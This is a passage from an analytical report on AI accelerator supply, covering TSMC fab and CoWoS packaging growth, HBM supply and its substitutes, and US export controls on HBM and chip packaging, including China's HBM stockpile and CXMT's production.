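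Comparing new processes at the same age is more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre process to have 45 percent more capacity in its first year than the first version of its 3-nanometre process had. The 3-nanometre process entered production at the end of 2022 and the 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, so the increase is about 13 percent a year. By this measure, TSMC's first-year capacity for new processes is growing far more slowly than its packaging capacity.

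TSMC can also expand one process by converting lines from another. TrendForce expects 3-nanometre capacity to rise from about 125,000 to 180,000 wafers per month in 2026. Yet the new 3-nanometre fabs start volume production only in 2027 and 2028, so the extra wafers must come from existing fabs, which can add tools, raise productivity and convert 5-nanometre lines. Conversion is fairly cheap because the 3-nanometre process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the 5-nanometre tools. But it reduces the 5-nanometre-class capacity that NVIDIA's B300 uses.

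The table below shows how these changes could affect TSMC's total capacity. It assumes that TSMC had 200,000 wafers per month of 5-nanometre capacity at the end of 2025, roughly in line with the supply used in the earlier B200 example. It also assumes that every additional 3-nanometre wafer replaces a 5-nanometre one.

| Process | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 35,000 | 100,000 | 186% |
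| 3 nm | 125,000 | 180,000 | 44% |
| 5 nm | 200,000 | 145,000 | −28% |
| Total | 360,000 | 425,000 | 18% |

If none of the 3-nanometre growth came from conversion, the total would grow by 33 percent. Either way, it grows much more slowly than CoWoS capacity in the same year. Total capacity matters more for AI chip output than 2-nanometre capacity does, because accelerators made on older processes are still useful.

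TSMC's longer-term figures also show moderate growth. In May it projected that its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity would grow 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether this and the 70 percent still held, Wei replied, "now is bigger", and gave no new numbers. According to 박, TSMC's capacity across all processes, including much older ones, has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. TSMC now plans to put most of its new capacity into leading-edge processes, so past growth may be a poor guide to the next few years.

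As the 2-nanometre process becomes a larger share of capacity, its growth will have more effect on the total. The table's total is 425,000 wafers across the three processes. Growth of 70 percent a year would take 2-nanometre capacity to 289,000 wafers by the end of 2028. If the two older processes stayed flat, total capacity would grow by 20 percent a year. If they grew by 25 percent a year, the total would grow by 37 percent a year, not far below the 41 percent planned for CoWoS. Packaging would still grow faster in that case, but a modest increase in TSMC's fab plans could reverse the order.

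Such an increase may already have happened. In October Wei said that yearly capacity for the 2-nanometre family would more than double in 2027, which may be nearly the same as a 70 percent rise in year-end capacity. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 35,000 to 100,000 wafers during 2026 and then to 170,000 during 2027, year-end capacity grows by 70 percent in 2027, but TSMC can process twice as many wafers that year as in 2026.

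Expansion time is therefore a stronger reason than growth rates to rank packaging above logic. If TSMC found in mid-2027 that it had underestimated demand, it could have more CoWoS lines running in the second half of 2028 if it had the floor space. A new fab begun at the same time would produce its first wafers in 2029 or 2030 and reach full volume a year or two later.

### Where HBM breaks the ranking

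HBM supply can grow as fast as packaging capacity in some years and as slowly as logic fab capacity in others. The HBM market grew by 94 percent in 2025, slightly more than CoWoS capacity, although higher prices may account for part of that growth. Micron forecasts growth of a little over 20 percent a year for all DRAM in 2027 and 2028, below TSMC's 25 percent for its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. HBM growth will slow towards the DRAM rate as manufacturers run out of other DRAM capacity to convert.

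Supply of advanced packaging and HBM grew at similar rates in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that packaging constraints eased that year while HBM became scarce. Ranking components by supply growth isn't enough to predict which will be the bottleneck, because it leaves out demand.

HBM output could still keep pace with CoWoS until the end of 2028. Suppose again that memory makers use 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers for HBM and that total wafer capacity grows by 22 percent a year. After two years they would have 149 wafers for every 100 they have now. They would need 40 of those to double HBM output and match TSMC's planned doubling of CoWoS capacity. That would leave 109 for ordinary DRAM, up from 80, which is enough for it to grow by about 17 percent a year.

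If HBM4 needs four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, rather than three times, doubling HBM output would take 53 wafers, and ordinary DRAM could grow by only about 9 percent a year. Shrinking the circuits would add some output to both. But TSMC's largest packages will hold more memory by 2028, so HBM output may have to more than double just to fill them.

HBM's place in the ranking therefore depends on how much growth in ordinary memory its makers are willing to give up, a decision they can revise in each year's contract round.

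## Substitutes for CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory

How fast packaging and memory capacity grow matters only while chip designers need both, and they can replace CoWoS more easily than HBM. Some designers are already moving away from CoWoS. In December 2026 Intel said it had begun making the first customer packages with EMIB-T, a rival process, and would increase production in 2027. Those packages still use HBM. Processors without HBM are on sale, but they either move data several times more slowly or hold very little of it.

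Whether buyers would replace a component depends on what it does in the chip and what they would give up by using an alternative. They can get around a rule on the component only once the alternative ships in volume, and who makes the alternative determines whether regulators can extend the rule to cover it.

### EMIB: bridges instead of an interposer

A CoWoS interposer carries thousands of short wires between the logic dies and the HBM, and it also spreads power and slower signals across the whole package. Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) uses silicon only for the short wires, in small bridges embedded in the package substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies. Everything else runs through the substrate. CoWoS-L has similar bridges, but TSMC puts them inside an interposer that spans the package, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* explains.

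EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges, so power can reach the chips from directly below instead of going around the bridges. Intel says this cuts voltage loss by 68 to 80 percent, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). This matters for HBM because newer generations must fit more power connections and more signal wires into the same space.

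Designers who choose EMIB-T give up dense wiring between dies that aren't neighbours. Those signals have to cross the coarser substrate or pass through several bridges. Ahmad and colleagues also find that TSMC is ahead in building capacitors and voltage regulators into its packages. Some of Intel's evidence is still preliminary, as the company has only simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E, the next memory generation, and by July had validated its finest contact spacing only on packages with two reticles of silicon.

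EMIB also has a lower yield. TrendForce cites a report that it has reached 90 percent, though that figure seems to come from validation tests rather than volume production. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo puts TSMC's 2026 target for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages at about 98 percent. If an EMIB package cost as much to make as a B200, each failure would waste about $4,900 of dies, memory and packaging. If TSMC meets its target, EMIB's lower yield would add about $440 to the cost of each good chip, a small amount for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. During a memory shortage, the wasted HBM would matter more than the added cost, because the same supply would produce 8 percent fewer accelerators.

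Large packages also tend to warp as they heat and cool, which misaligns their contacts. Intel's first EMIB-T product measures about 120 by 120 millimetres, 2.25 times the area of earlier 80-millimetre packages. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240-millimetre sample. Removing the interposer shifts the difficulty to the substrate, which was already scarce in 2026.

Intel says it is the only company producing packages nine reticles in size (권, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). That figure isn't directly comparable with TSMC's 5.5 reticles, because Intel adds up the area of the logic and memory dies, while TSMC measures the interposer beneath them (GeekRadar, 2026, *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers*).

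### When EMIB could take a large share

Intel has validated HBM from all three memory makers for packages of this size, which removes one obstacle to volume production. It has not named its first customer or disclosed the yield at 120 millimetres. Its timetable may also slip. According to TrendForce, Intel vice president John Pitzer expected in December 2025 that EMIB would make a meaningful contribution in the second half of 2026. A year later, the first EMIB-T product was only in initial production.

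The best evidence of large volumes is Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*. If each CoWoS wafer held 16 TPUs (Google's AI accelerators) and 90 percent worked, as in the B200 example, 3 million would need about 208,000 wafers. That is 7 or 8 percent of what TSMC could process in 2028 if it meets its plans, or about 15 percent if the TPU packages were twice as large. One customer's order could therefore put a noticeable share of AI chip production outside any rule that covers only CoWoS.

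Microsoft's first two Maia accelerators used CoWoS-S, but in November it agreed with Intel to use EMIB for future in-house chips, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). The companies gave no volumes.

The shortage of CoWoS gave Intel a chance to win packaging customers. NVIDIA secured more than 60 percent of CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026, and Google reportedly cut its 2026 TPU target by a million for lack of packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*. Pitzer argued that customers had since begun to choose EMIB for its technical merits. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Google's reported booking is for a year when TSMC plans to have twice its present capacity, so some customers will probably stay with Intel after the shortage ends.

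Regulating EMIB would also involve more countries. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico. It plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging complex in Penang, Malaysia, and it has reportedly set up the EMIB process at an Amkor plant in South Korea. Inspectors could see nearly all CoWoS lines with Taiwan's permission, but they would also need permission from the United States, Malaysia and South Korea to see EMIB lines.

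TSMC still makes many of the logic dies that go into these packages. Microsoft's newest accelerator, the Maia 300, uses compute dies made on a TSMC 2-nanometre process. A regulator that counts logic dies would therefore cover such a chip wherever it is packaged.

### Other packaging companies, and TSMC's own successor

OSATs do overflow work for TSMC, but they also have their own packaging processes. ASE's FOCoS and Amkor's S-SWIFT connect dies through thin layers of polymer and copper, much as CoWoS-R does, and ASE has a version with embedded silicon bridges that resembles CoWoS-L. These processes differ little from CoWoS physically, so they matter mainly because they add suppliers. They are less proven with the largest AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, EMIB is the only alternative to CoWoS that AI chip makers can realistically qualify in volume before the end of the decade.

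TSMC is developing its own successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). It replaces round wafers with larger rectangular glass panels, according to *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026). The new shape helps because large rectangular interposers fit badly on a round wafer. A square interposer of 14 reticles, the size TSMC plans for 2028, has sides of about 110 millimetres. Only three fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, covering about half of it. A 310-millimetre square panel would hold four, and a 515-millimetre one would hold sixteen.

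Forecasts of when CoPoS will reach volume production differ by about two years. TrendForce expects trial production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, according to 中央社's *台積電布局CoPoS 集邦：設備材料商進入驗證關鍵期* (2026). DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) reports that commercialization is unlikely before 2030 because vertical connections through glass are difficult to make. The later date is at least plausible, since the first demonstration tools were only entering validation at a TSMC subsidiary in June.

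It is also unclear which chips would use CoPoS. TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香，郭明錤：台積電 CoPoS 封裝 2028 下半年登場* (2026) reports Kuo's view that CoPoS is meant to make packages above 9.5 reticles economical. But TSMC says panels won't soon replace CoWoS for the largest AI processors (Shilov, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*, 2026).

TSMC would run the CoPoS lines, so a regulator with access to TSMC could cover them by amending a definition, without negotiating with a new company. That isn't true of all panel packaging, since Samsung entered that market before TSMC.

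### Accelerators without HBM

A substitute for HBM has to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The processor rereads the model's weights for every token, so for a single user the time per token can't be shorter than

time per token = bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

The table applies this to a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. It compares the B300 with three products that don't use HBM. The RTX PRO 6000 is an NVIDIA workstation card with GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. The GB10 is the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer and uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones. Groq's first chip has only on-chip SRAM.

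| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Chips to hold the model | Shortest time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1 | 8.75 ms |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 1 | 39 ms |
| GB10 | LPDDR5X | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 1 | 256 ms |
| Groq's first chip | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 305 | 0.9 ms, plus transfers between chips |

The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR memory and needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. It connects to its memory through 512 data wires, few enough to fit on an ordinary substrate and circuit board, while the B300 uses 8,192. Each wire runs about three and a half times as fast as the B300's, but that makes up for only part of the difference, so the card has less than a quarter of the B300's bandwidth. It also has a third of the B300's memory capacity.

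At 39 milliseconds per token, the card still produces about 26 tokens a second, faster than most people read, so a single user would hardly notice the missing HBM. It would matter to a company serving thousands of users, because the card has only 26 gigabytes left after loading the model. That is too little for even one of the 42.9-gigabyte conversation caches described earlier, whereas the B300 has room for five.

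Matching the bandwidth of one B300 takes about four and a half RTX PRO 6000s. Their dies are about 750 square millimetres each, so together they need roughly twice as much advanced logic silicon as the B300. Because TSMC's newest processes are also in short supply, the industry as a whole couldn't get around the HBM shortage this way, but a single company or country could if it had enough logic dies and accepted slower links between the cards.

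GDDR suits work that needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, such as generating images or processing a long prompt before the model starts its answer. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for long prompts that uses GDDR7.

**LPDDR** is slower still, but designers can attach a lot of it. Qualcomm's AI200 card, announced in 2025, has 768 gigabytes, more than two and a half times the B300's capacity. LPDDR works best with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For example, a model with 400 billion one-byte weights that uses 17 billion of them per token wouldn't fit on a B300. It would fit on a card with 768 gigabytes, and with a bandwidth of only 0.5 terabytes per second, that card would produce a token in 34 milliseconds for a single user. The advantage shrinks when the card serves many users at once, because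 their tokens use different weights and the card has to read more of them.

GDDR and LPDDR are both types of DRAM, and the three HBM makers dominate production of both, although China's CXMT also makes LPDDR. Designers who switch from HBM therefore remain exposed to the DRAM shortage, but they need less wafer capacity per gigabyte, since HBM takes about three times as much as ordinary DRAM.

**SRAM**, which sits on the processor itself, is the only one of these alternatives that uses no DRAM. It is extremely fast but takes up a great deal of silicon. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model needs two wafers. Under the earlier yield assumptions, two wafers of the same process family would supply the dies for about 37 B200s, which together have 7,100 gigabytes of HBM.

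SRAM chips suit customers who will pay for very fast answers from models of moderate size. These chips need a lot of silicon, which helps explain why both Groq and Cerebras later added external DRAM. Groq's first chip used no HBM or CoWoS, and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made it on an older 14-nanometre process, so it needed no TSMC wafers either. Few AI chips have avoided all three, and none of the rules considered so far would have covered this one.

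### Changing HBM without giving it up

Some designers are altering HBM instead of replacing it. The industry standard fixes how a memory stack connects to a processor. In custom HBM, the chip designer replaces that connection and the base die but keeps the same DRAM dies. Marvell, an American chip designer, reaches 4.1 terabytes per second per stack with 1,024 data channels, half as many as standard HBM4. Marvell says this saves about 60 percent of the processor area that serves the memory. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that area at 16 percent of NVIDIA's Rubin die, so a similar saving would free nearly a tenth of the die for computing.

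NVIDIA has announced custom HBM for Feynman, its accelerator generation due in 2028. A rule that defined HBM by its standard interface could then fail to cover the memory in the world's best-selling accelerators, even though the same three companies would still be stacking the same kind of DRAM.

A custom base die can also connect to LPDDR to give the accelerator more memory. AMD's upcoming MI450 will support LPDDR alongside its HBM. As these designs spread, the amount of HBM on a chip will be a less reliable guide to how large a model it can hold.

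### Which substitutes defeat a definition

| Substitute | Who makes it | In volume | Escapes a rule naming CoWoS | Escapes a rule naming HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIB-T | Intel, possibly with Amkor | From 2027 | Yes | No |
| OSATs' own processes | ASE, Amkor | Limited so far | Yes | No |
| CoPoS | TSMC | 2028 to 2030 | Yes | No |
| SPHBM4 on an organic substrate | The three HBM makers | Standard published in 2026 | Yes | If the rule specifies the number of wires |
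| Custom HBM | The three HBM makers, with logic foundries | About 2028 | No, if packaged with CoWoS | If the rule refers to the industry standard |
| GDDR | The three HBM makers | Now | Yes | Yes |
| LPDDR | The three HBM makers and CXMT | Now | Yes, on an ordinary substrate | Yes |
| SRAM only | Logic foundries | Now, in small numbers | Yes | Yes |

A rule that names CoWoS is the weakest kind, because the name covers only one company's process. TSMC could package the same accelerator on a panel, and the rule would not apply. Naming the silicon interposer instead wouldn't help much, since EMIB doesn't use one and the interposer in CoWoS-R is made of polymer and copper.

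Regulators could avoid most of these gaps by describing the package as logic dies together with stacks of DRAM wired through the silicon. That wording covers EMIB, CoPoS, SPHBM4 and custom HBM without naming any of them. But it wouldn't give regulators access to Intel's plants, so each new packaging company would still have to join the agreement.

A rule based on HBM cannot cover chips that do not use it, but a rule could instead limit memory bandwidth, whatever the type of memory. A limit between 2 and 8 terabytes per second would cover the B300 but not the RTX PRO 6000, though a buyer could match the B300's total bandwidth by combining several RTX PRO 6000s. A rule based on SRAM is harder to write because every modern processor contains some. One of AMD's server CPUs has more than 1,100 megabytes of on-chip cache, about five times as much as Groq's first chip, so any limit on SRAM capacity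 low enough to cover Groq's chip would also cover the CPU.

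## US export controls on memory and packaging

The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Since January 2025 it has also relied on packaging companies to help identify processors that need an export licence. Both rules were still in force in late November 2026. Chinese companies bought so much HBM before the HBM rule took effect that the rule probably did little to limit their output of AI chips for nearly two years. The rule will probably matter most from about 2027, as those stocks run out, until Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM themselves.

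### What the HBM rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines HBM by how much data it can move for its size. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where

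memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack / area of the stack

BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers switch to a larger number of smaller stacks.

The eight HBM3E stacks in a B300 together supply 8 terabytes per second, so each supplies 1,000 gigabytes per second. A stack covers roughly 121 square millimetres (11 by 11), which gives it a bandwidth density of about 8.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, four times the threshold. The table compares this with the densities of older HBM and the GDDR7 used in graphics cards, also using approximate areas.

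| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to a Chinese chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,000 | 121 | 8.3 | Needs a licence |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Needs a licence |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Needs a licence unless it meets the terms of an exception |
| GDDR7 | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | Outside the HBM rule |

This definition avoids some weaknesses of rules that name a product. It covers any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM, so it includes custom HBM. It also does not depend on the number of wires, so it should cover SPHBM4.

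Most HBM comes from South Korea, and a stack can go from a Korean factory to a Chinese buyer without passing through the United States. BIS controls these sales through a foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In explaining a related provision, BIS said companies could presume that any integrated circuit had been made with at least one such tool. The United States can therefore restrict Korean HBM without a South Korean law, but it would need South Korea's permission to inspect factories there. This authority depends on memory makers continuing to need American tools.

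Sellers need a licence to ship HBM to China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies from those places, wherever they operate. BIS normally refuses these licences but approves them for sales to foreign companies' operations in China. The rule also restricts some of the machines used to make HBM, including those that etch deep holes for the wiring between layers.

### Finished chips and older memory

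HBM packaged with a processor is exempt from the HBM rule if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its existing controls on AI chips would cover such products. But those controls apply only above certain performance levels, so if the processor in such a package is too weak to reach them, neither rule covers the HBM.

BIS also created a licence exception for HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which in practice covers roughly the HBM2 generation. CXMT was already making HBM2 when the rule came out, so the exception gave Chinese designers little they couldn't eventually buy at home.

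The conditions are still of interest because they amount to a small accounting system for memory stacks. The seller must be based in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the chip's designer, and ship directly to the packaging plant. If an American or allied company owns the plant, that company confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks in them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the seller must resolve the difference before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, the tolerance is 1,000, enough for 125 chips with eight stacks each.

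A separate temporary licence lets companies have HBM built into products in China if, broadly, any resulting AI chips are for use elsewhere. BIS set it to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Packaging companies as checkers

A foundry knows the process used to make a die, but it may not know how many dies another company will later package together. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company assemble them into a more powerful product.

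BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reverses the burden of proof. BIS presumes that a logic chip made on an advanced process is an AI chip for data centres and needs a licence, wherever in the world it is going. According to 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, a report in the Korean newspaper ETNews, this applies to processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

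- The chip's designer has approved or authorised status under the rule.
- The foundry verifies the finished chip itself.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

The B300 has 208 billion transistors, about seven times that limit. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

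BIS uses packaging as the point where someone can count the transistors in a finished product, without limiting how much packaging anyone can do. The count works equally well whether packaging is scarce or plentiful. But BIS has to keep its list of approved packaging companies up to date as more companies learn to package AI chips, and it has to trust what they report.

### Both rules in late 2026

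BIS narrowed the due-diligence rule after 22 months with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Some chip designers can no longer rely on a check by a foundry or packaging company. According to 이형두, the change affects designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Their chips can now overcome the presumption only if the designer itself is approved or authorised.

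BIS wanted to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. Counting transistors during packaging was evidently not enough by itself, so for designers in these countries, BIS now in effect relies on knowing who the customer is instead.

BIS has been slower to tighten the rules for designers elsewhere. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the 2025 rule set a time limit on provisional "authorised" status that was due to take effect on 13 April 2026. Designers would then have lost the status 180 days after applying for full approval. BIS (2026) postponed the limit only days before it was due to take effect.

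The HBM rule remains in place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists HBM as an existing category of controlled goods. BIS left HBM out of its new restrictions on data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies, presumably because data centres buy finished chips rather than loose memory. The public can comment on the November changes until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise them.

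The United States has opened a legal way for China to get HBM in finished chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E. Every H200 sold to China under a licence contains memory that a Chinese chip designer would normally not be allowed to buy separately.

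### The stockpile of 13 million stacks

Chinese companies had plenty of time to prepare for the HBM rule. AI Frontiers reports that the US government signalled for nine months that restrictions were coming. BIS then announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave sellers until 31 December to comply. By this account, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month.

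An AI Frontiers article calculates that these stocks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. That figure assumes that every packaged chip works, while the article's estimate of what China's own HBM production can support assumes that only 70 percent do. The table applies both assumptions to each source of memory.

| Source of HBM | Stacks | Chips if all work | Chips if 70% work |
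|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the announcement | 6 million | 750,000 | 525,000 |
| Bought in December 2024 | 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 |
| Chinese production in 2026 (forecast) | 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 |
| Total | 20 million | 2.5 million | 1.75 million |

With the lower yield, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.1 million chips. If Chinese companies used it to build 600,000 working chips a year, it would last until late 2026. Like NVIDIA's die bank in 2023, the stockpile delays the effect of a cut in supply.

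The December figure of 7 million stacks is surprisingly high. If the stacks held 16 gigabytes each, as many older ones did, they would total 112 million gigabytes, more than half of the roughly 210 million the whole industry made per month in the third quarter of 2025, when output was higher. Samsung probably sold a large inventory, or the estimate is too high. An inventory is plausible because NVIDIA hadn't yet approved Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E. The reported value of the sales, a little over $1 billion, also fits within the $2.65 billion of HBM that went to buyers other than the four largest AI chip designers that quarter.

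Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM. *Export Controls and HBM*, by the analyst Ray Wang (December 2024), cites an estimate that Chinese AI chips used 1 percent of the world's HBM that year, and reports that China provided 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue. Even if Samsung's market share was then only 15 percent, as it was in mid-2025, its sales to China would have been 3 percent of the world total, three times what Chinese chips used.

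After the deadline, in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly shipped more Samsung HBM to China in packages with very simple processors, from which buyers could recover the memory. SemiAnalysis infers that this trade has stopped from the companies' revenues, which have returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, and the incentive to smuggle remains strong while foreign HBM is better and more plentiful than Chinese HBM.

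### How much HBM China can make

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that China would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, and that this would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means complete stacks. Seven million stacks would be enough for 612,500 chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent yield. If "dies" meant individual DRAM dies, with eight in each stack, the same supply would be enough for fewer than 77,000 chips. The estimate should therefore be quoted in stacks.

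The 7 million stacks that China is forecast to produce in a year would hold 112 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each, or about 4 percent of a year's world output at the rate of late 2025. NVIDIA's stock of about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 held nearly 99 million gigabytes of HBM. If most of those chips went to China, it would get nearly as much memory through the exemption for finished products as from a year of its own production, and the memory would be of a newer generation.

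The forecast also assumes that CXMT can move quickly to a new product. In February CXMT was still making HBM2, which Samsung had mass-produced in 2016, and was reportedly skipping HBM2E to develop HBM3. To meet the forecast, CXMT and other Chinese makers would have to start making HBM3 and produce millions of stacks within the year. Samsung, with far more experience, needed 19 months to get a single product approved by NVIDIA. Huawei has few alternatives, so it may accept lower quality than NVIDIA does, but it can't use stacks that fail.

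Two estimates of CXMT's lag measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't necessarily show rapid progress. In December 2024 Wang put China six to eight years behind, based on the HBM2 that CXMT had just begun to mass-produce. Fourteen months later AI Frontiers estimated three to four years, based on the HBM3 that CXMT was developing. CXMT's mass production was at HBM2 on both dates.

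By mid-2026 CXMT had a tenth of the ordinary DRAM market, so it probably has enough wafers to make far more HBM than the forecast assumes. If HBM takes a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers, as assumed earlier, seven million stacks would need about 0.9 percent of all DRAM wafers. That would be about a tenth of CXMT's wafers if its share of wafers is similar to its share of the market, or a fifth if it also gets only half as much memory from each wafer as the leaders do.

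CXMT could therefore increase its HBM output several times over by converting ordinary DRAM production, as the three leaders have done. Making DRAM dies that run fast enough for HBM3 and stacking them with few failures would be harder. If CXMT converted production during a memory shortage, it would also give up profitable sales of ordinary DRAM, though the Chinese government may want it to do so anyway.

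Equipment could later limit CXMT's HBM production. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand or develop newer generations.

But the tool controls have gaps. BIS exempted suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls, and these suppliers can still sell China some older lithography machines. Chinese manufacturers can make finer patterns with these machines by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and causes more defects. The December 2024 rules also left out equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that makers will probably need for future HBM.

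BIS also kept CXMT off the Entity List, its list of companies that US firms need a special licence to supply. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which gets 45 percent of its revenue from China.

### Whether memory is China's tightest limit

In 2024 BIS said that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. All three companies that can supply it in large quantities now need US permission to sell it to China, and normally can't get it. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has relied mainly on HBM stockpiled before this requirement took effect. AI Frontiers expects Chinese HBM production to fall far short of demand and to limit how many advanced AI chips Huawei can make.

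This is a strong case that memory will become the tightest limit once the stocks are gone, but the case is weaker for 2025 and 2026. If the stockpile estimate and the 2026 production forecast are right, China had enough HBM for about 1.75 million working chips over those two years, or 875,000 a year. Memory was the bottleneck only if Chinese foundries and packaging plants could have supplied more than that. Wang reported that SMIC, Huawei's chipmaking partner, was struggling to get acceptable yields on processes below 7 nanometres. If logic dies were scarcer than memory, the stockpile will last beyond 2026 and the HBM rule will take longer to have an effect.

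Packaging may be another limit. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, cites a Chinese securities-industry report from March that identified packaging capacity, not chip fabrication, as the main constraint on China's AI chips. Securities firms have an interest in promoting the industries they cover, and as Wilcox describes it, the report compares packaging with fabrication, not memory. Still, China needs something like CoWoS to use any HBM. Wang noted that the Chinese companies JCET and Tongfu had comparable processes, but that it was unclear how well those processes worked with Chinese memory and processors.

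The HBM rule has probably had a clearer effect on the quality of Chinese chips than on their number. Eight HBM2E stacks provide about 3.3 terabytes per second, roughly the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. A chip with that memory would need at least 21 milliseconds to produce each token for a single user of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, compared with 8.75 milliseconds for a B300. Even with a large stockpile of old memory, Chinese designers fall further behind with each new generation they can't buy.

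### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

The main argument against the HBM rule is that it gives Chinese memory makers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Wang attributes China's late start in HBM more to underinvestment than to export controls. CXMT had little reason to develop HBM while Chinese AI chips used 1 percent of the world's supply and Samsung was willing to provide it. Once Chinese companies could no longer buy foreign HBM, Huawei and others had to support a domestic supplier even if its product was worse. Wang also expected more government money and closer cooperation between China's chip designers, memory makers and packaging companies.

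It is hard to say how much the rule accelerated CXMT's work on HBM, because CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2 when BIS announced the restrictions, and Huawei and the Chinese government were reportedly already supporting domestic HBM. Some of this activity may have been a response to earlier US controls or to months of hints about new ones. The worldwide HBM shortage would have given Chinese companies another reason to invest. CXMT would probably have entered the market without the rule, but more slowly and with less certain demand.

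Faster investment also has to outweigh the loss of access to foreign tools and memory. The three leaders earn far more from HBM than CXMT does and can spend that money on the next generation. Wang concluded that controls would force Chinese companies onto "costlier, slower, and more challenging paths" without stopping them. CXMT's record since then fits that prediction fairly well. Its ordinary DRAM business has grown rapidly, but by early 2026 its only HBM in production was HBM2.

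US policy on finished chips also works against the incentive to buy Chinese products. According to AI Frontiers, one reason for allowing H200 sales was that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want inferior Chinese ones. Weaker demand for Huawei's chips would reduce demand for CXMT's HBM. The strategy works only if Huawei can't soon make a better chip than the H200, so AI Frontiers considers strong HBM controls essential. The drawback is that the H200 sales directly supply China with computing power.

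### Tongfu's licence from AMD

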